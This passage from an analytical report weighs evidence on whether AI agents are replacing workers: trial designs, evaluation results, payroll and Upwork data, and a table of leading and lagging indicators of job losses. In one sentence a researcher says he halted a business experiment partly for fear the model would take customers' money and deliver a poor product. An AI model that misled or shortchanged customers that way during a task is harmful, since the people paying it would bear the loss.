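A trial could test the last of these predictions. Researchers could give the same agent to 40 teams, with 20 carrying on as before and 20 first spending a month redesigning their work. A large difference in output between the two groups would mean that organisations are the bottleneck. A small difference would mean that the agent is either good enough to help teams however they work or not good enough to help any of them, and the teams' level of output would show which.

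Results so far on open-ended work support the view of Kapoor and his co-authors. METR's researchers found no use for the evaluations that models designed, and Epoch's staff accepted none of the models' work. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make $20,000 a year and need only 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to plan a newsletter for equipment sales staff. It gave the plan a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, partly because he feared it would take customers' money and deliver a poor product.

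None of this is strong evidence against a forecast for 2027, when the best models will be several generations newer. Both sides could also be right about different workplaces. AI companies do most of their research in software, know how to use agents and can change their methods in a week, while a hospital may need a year to approve a new program. An agent that passed every trial in 2027 wouldn't refute Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, because they expect much of the delay to come after that point. The most useful measure is how long a firm takes to change its staffing after an agent passes its trial.

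### High scores and small effects on employment

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records to track employment at 25,000 American firms. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to April 2026, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 2.0% in the least exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0% in the least exposed.

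Over the whole period, that is a fall of about 12% for one group of young workers and a rise of 7% for the other. Workers of that age made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample. If 38% of them were in the most exposed occupations, the same share as among all workers, the gap is roughly 0.5% of total employment over more than three years. A change that makes it much harder for a young programmer to find work can therefore have little effect on the national figures.

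Economists disagree about how much of the decline in junior hiring AI caused. In the Lab's survey of the research, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger find that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard find similar age patterns in Denmark, but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler attribute the decline to remote work. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear employment effect in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

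One of the Lab's results fits substitution better than a general slump. Young workers' employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where people mostly delegate whole tasks to AI, but it had no clear relationship with how often people used AI as a collaborator. This is only a correlation, and the occupations differ in many other ways.

Newer data on agents point in the same direction. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, measured how closely American firms' share prices moved with the use of AI agents and compared this with 34.8 million job advertisements. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure predicted 2.1% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months, mainly for non-senior jobs. But share prices also fall when investors expect AI to take a firm's customers, so some of these firms may have hired fewer people because they were losing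 business, rather than because agents were doing the work.

High trial scores are compatible with small aggregate effects, partly because the two were measured at different times. The Stanford data end in April 2026, when the best agent could do about 4% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, so no published payroll data yet reflect how employers used it. The later links in the chain explain more of the difference, since even firms that use agents may let staff leave gradually or give them other work.

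Work can also disappear before agents score well. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million contracts on Upwork up to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while their price became a better one. Clients could write a short text with a chatbot themselves, or hire a cheaper freelancer who used one, without needing an agent that could finish an 11-hour project. The index left out content writing because AI was already good at it, so it could not capture some of the earliest effects.

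### Results that should come before job losses

Some trial results should change before employment does and others only afterwards.

| Result | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores on prepared tasks | Leading, perhaps by years | Capability is only the first link |
| Success on every repeat of a random sample of a firm's own tasks | Leading | Employers can't plan around an agent that works on some days |
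| Less staff time spent on checking and interventions | Leading | Savings appear here before a firm changes its staffing |
| Tasks that an organisation stops giving to people | Leading for jobs, lagging for capability | Staff have already decided to trust the agent |
| An agent that matches a human manager over several months | Leading for whole roles | It covers duties that no task list includes |
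| Fewer advertisements for junior staff | Early sign of lower employment | Firms can stop hiring faster than they can dismiss people |
| Company reports of smaller teams, and national employment | Lagging | They record decisions that firms have already made |

A leading indicator can still be a false alarm. Demand for the work may grow, or a firm may find that the agent was handling only the easy cases. Several of these indicators moving together in the same occupation would be much stronger evidence than one record score.

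The time staff spend checking the agent's work may be the most useful measure for forecasting automation, but few trials report it. On tasks like GDPval's, an employer who trusted the agent enough to review only one task in ten would cut the average review time from 109 minutes a task to about 11. Staff logs would show the change that week, but employment figures might not show it for a year or more.
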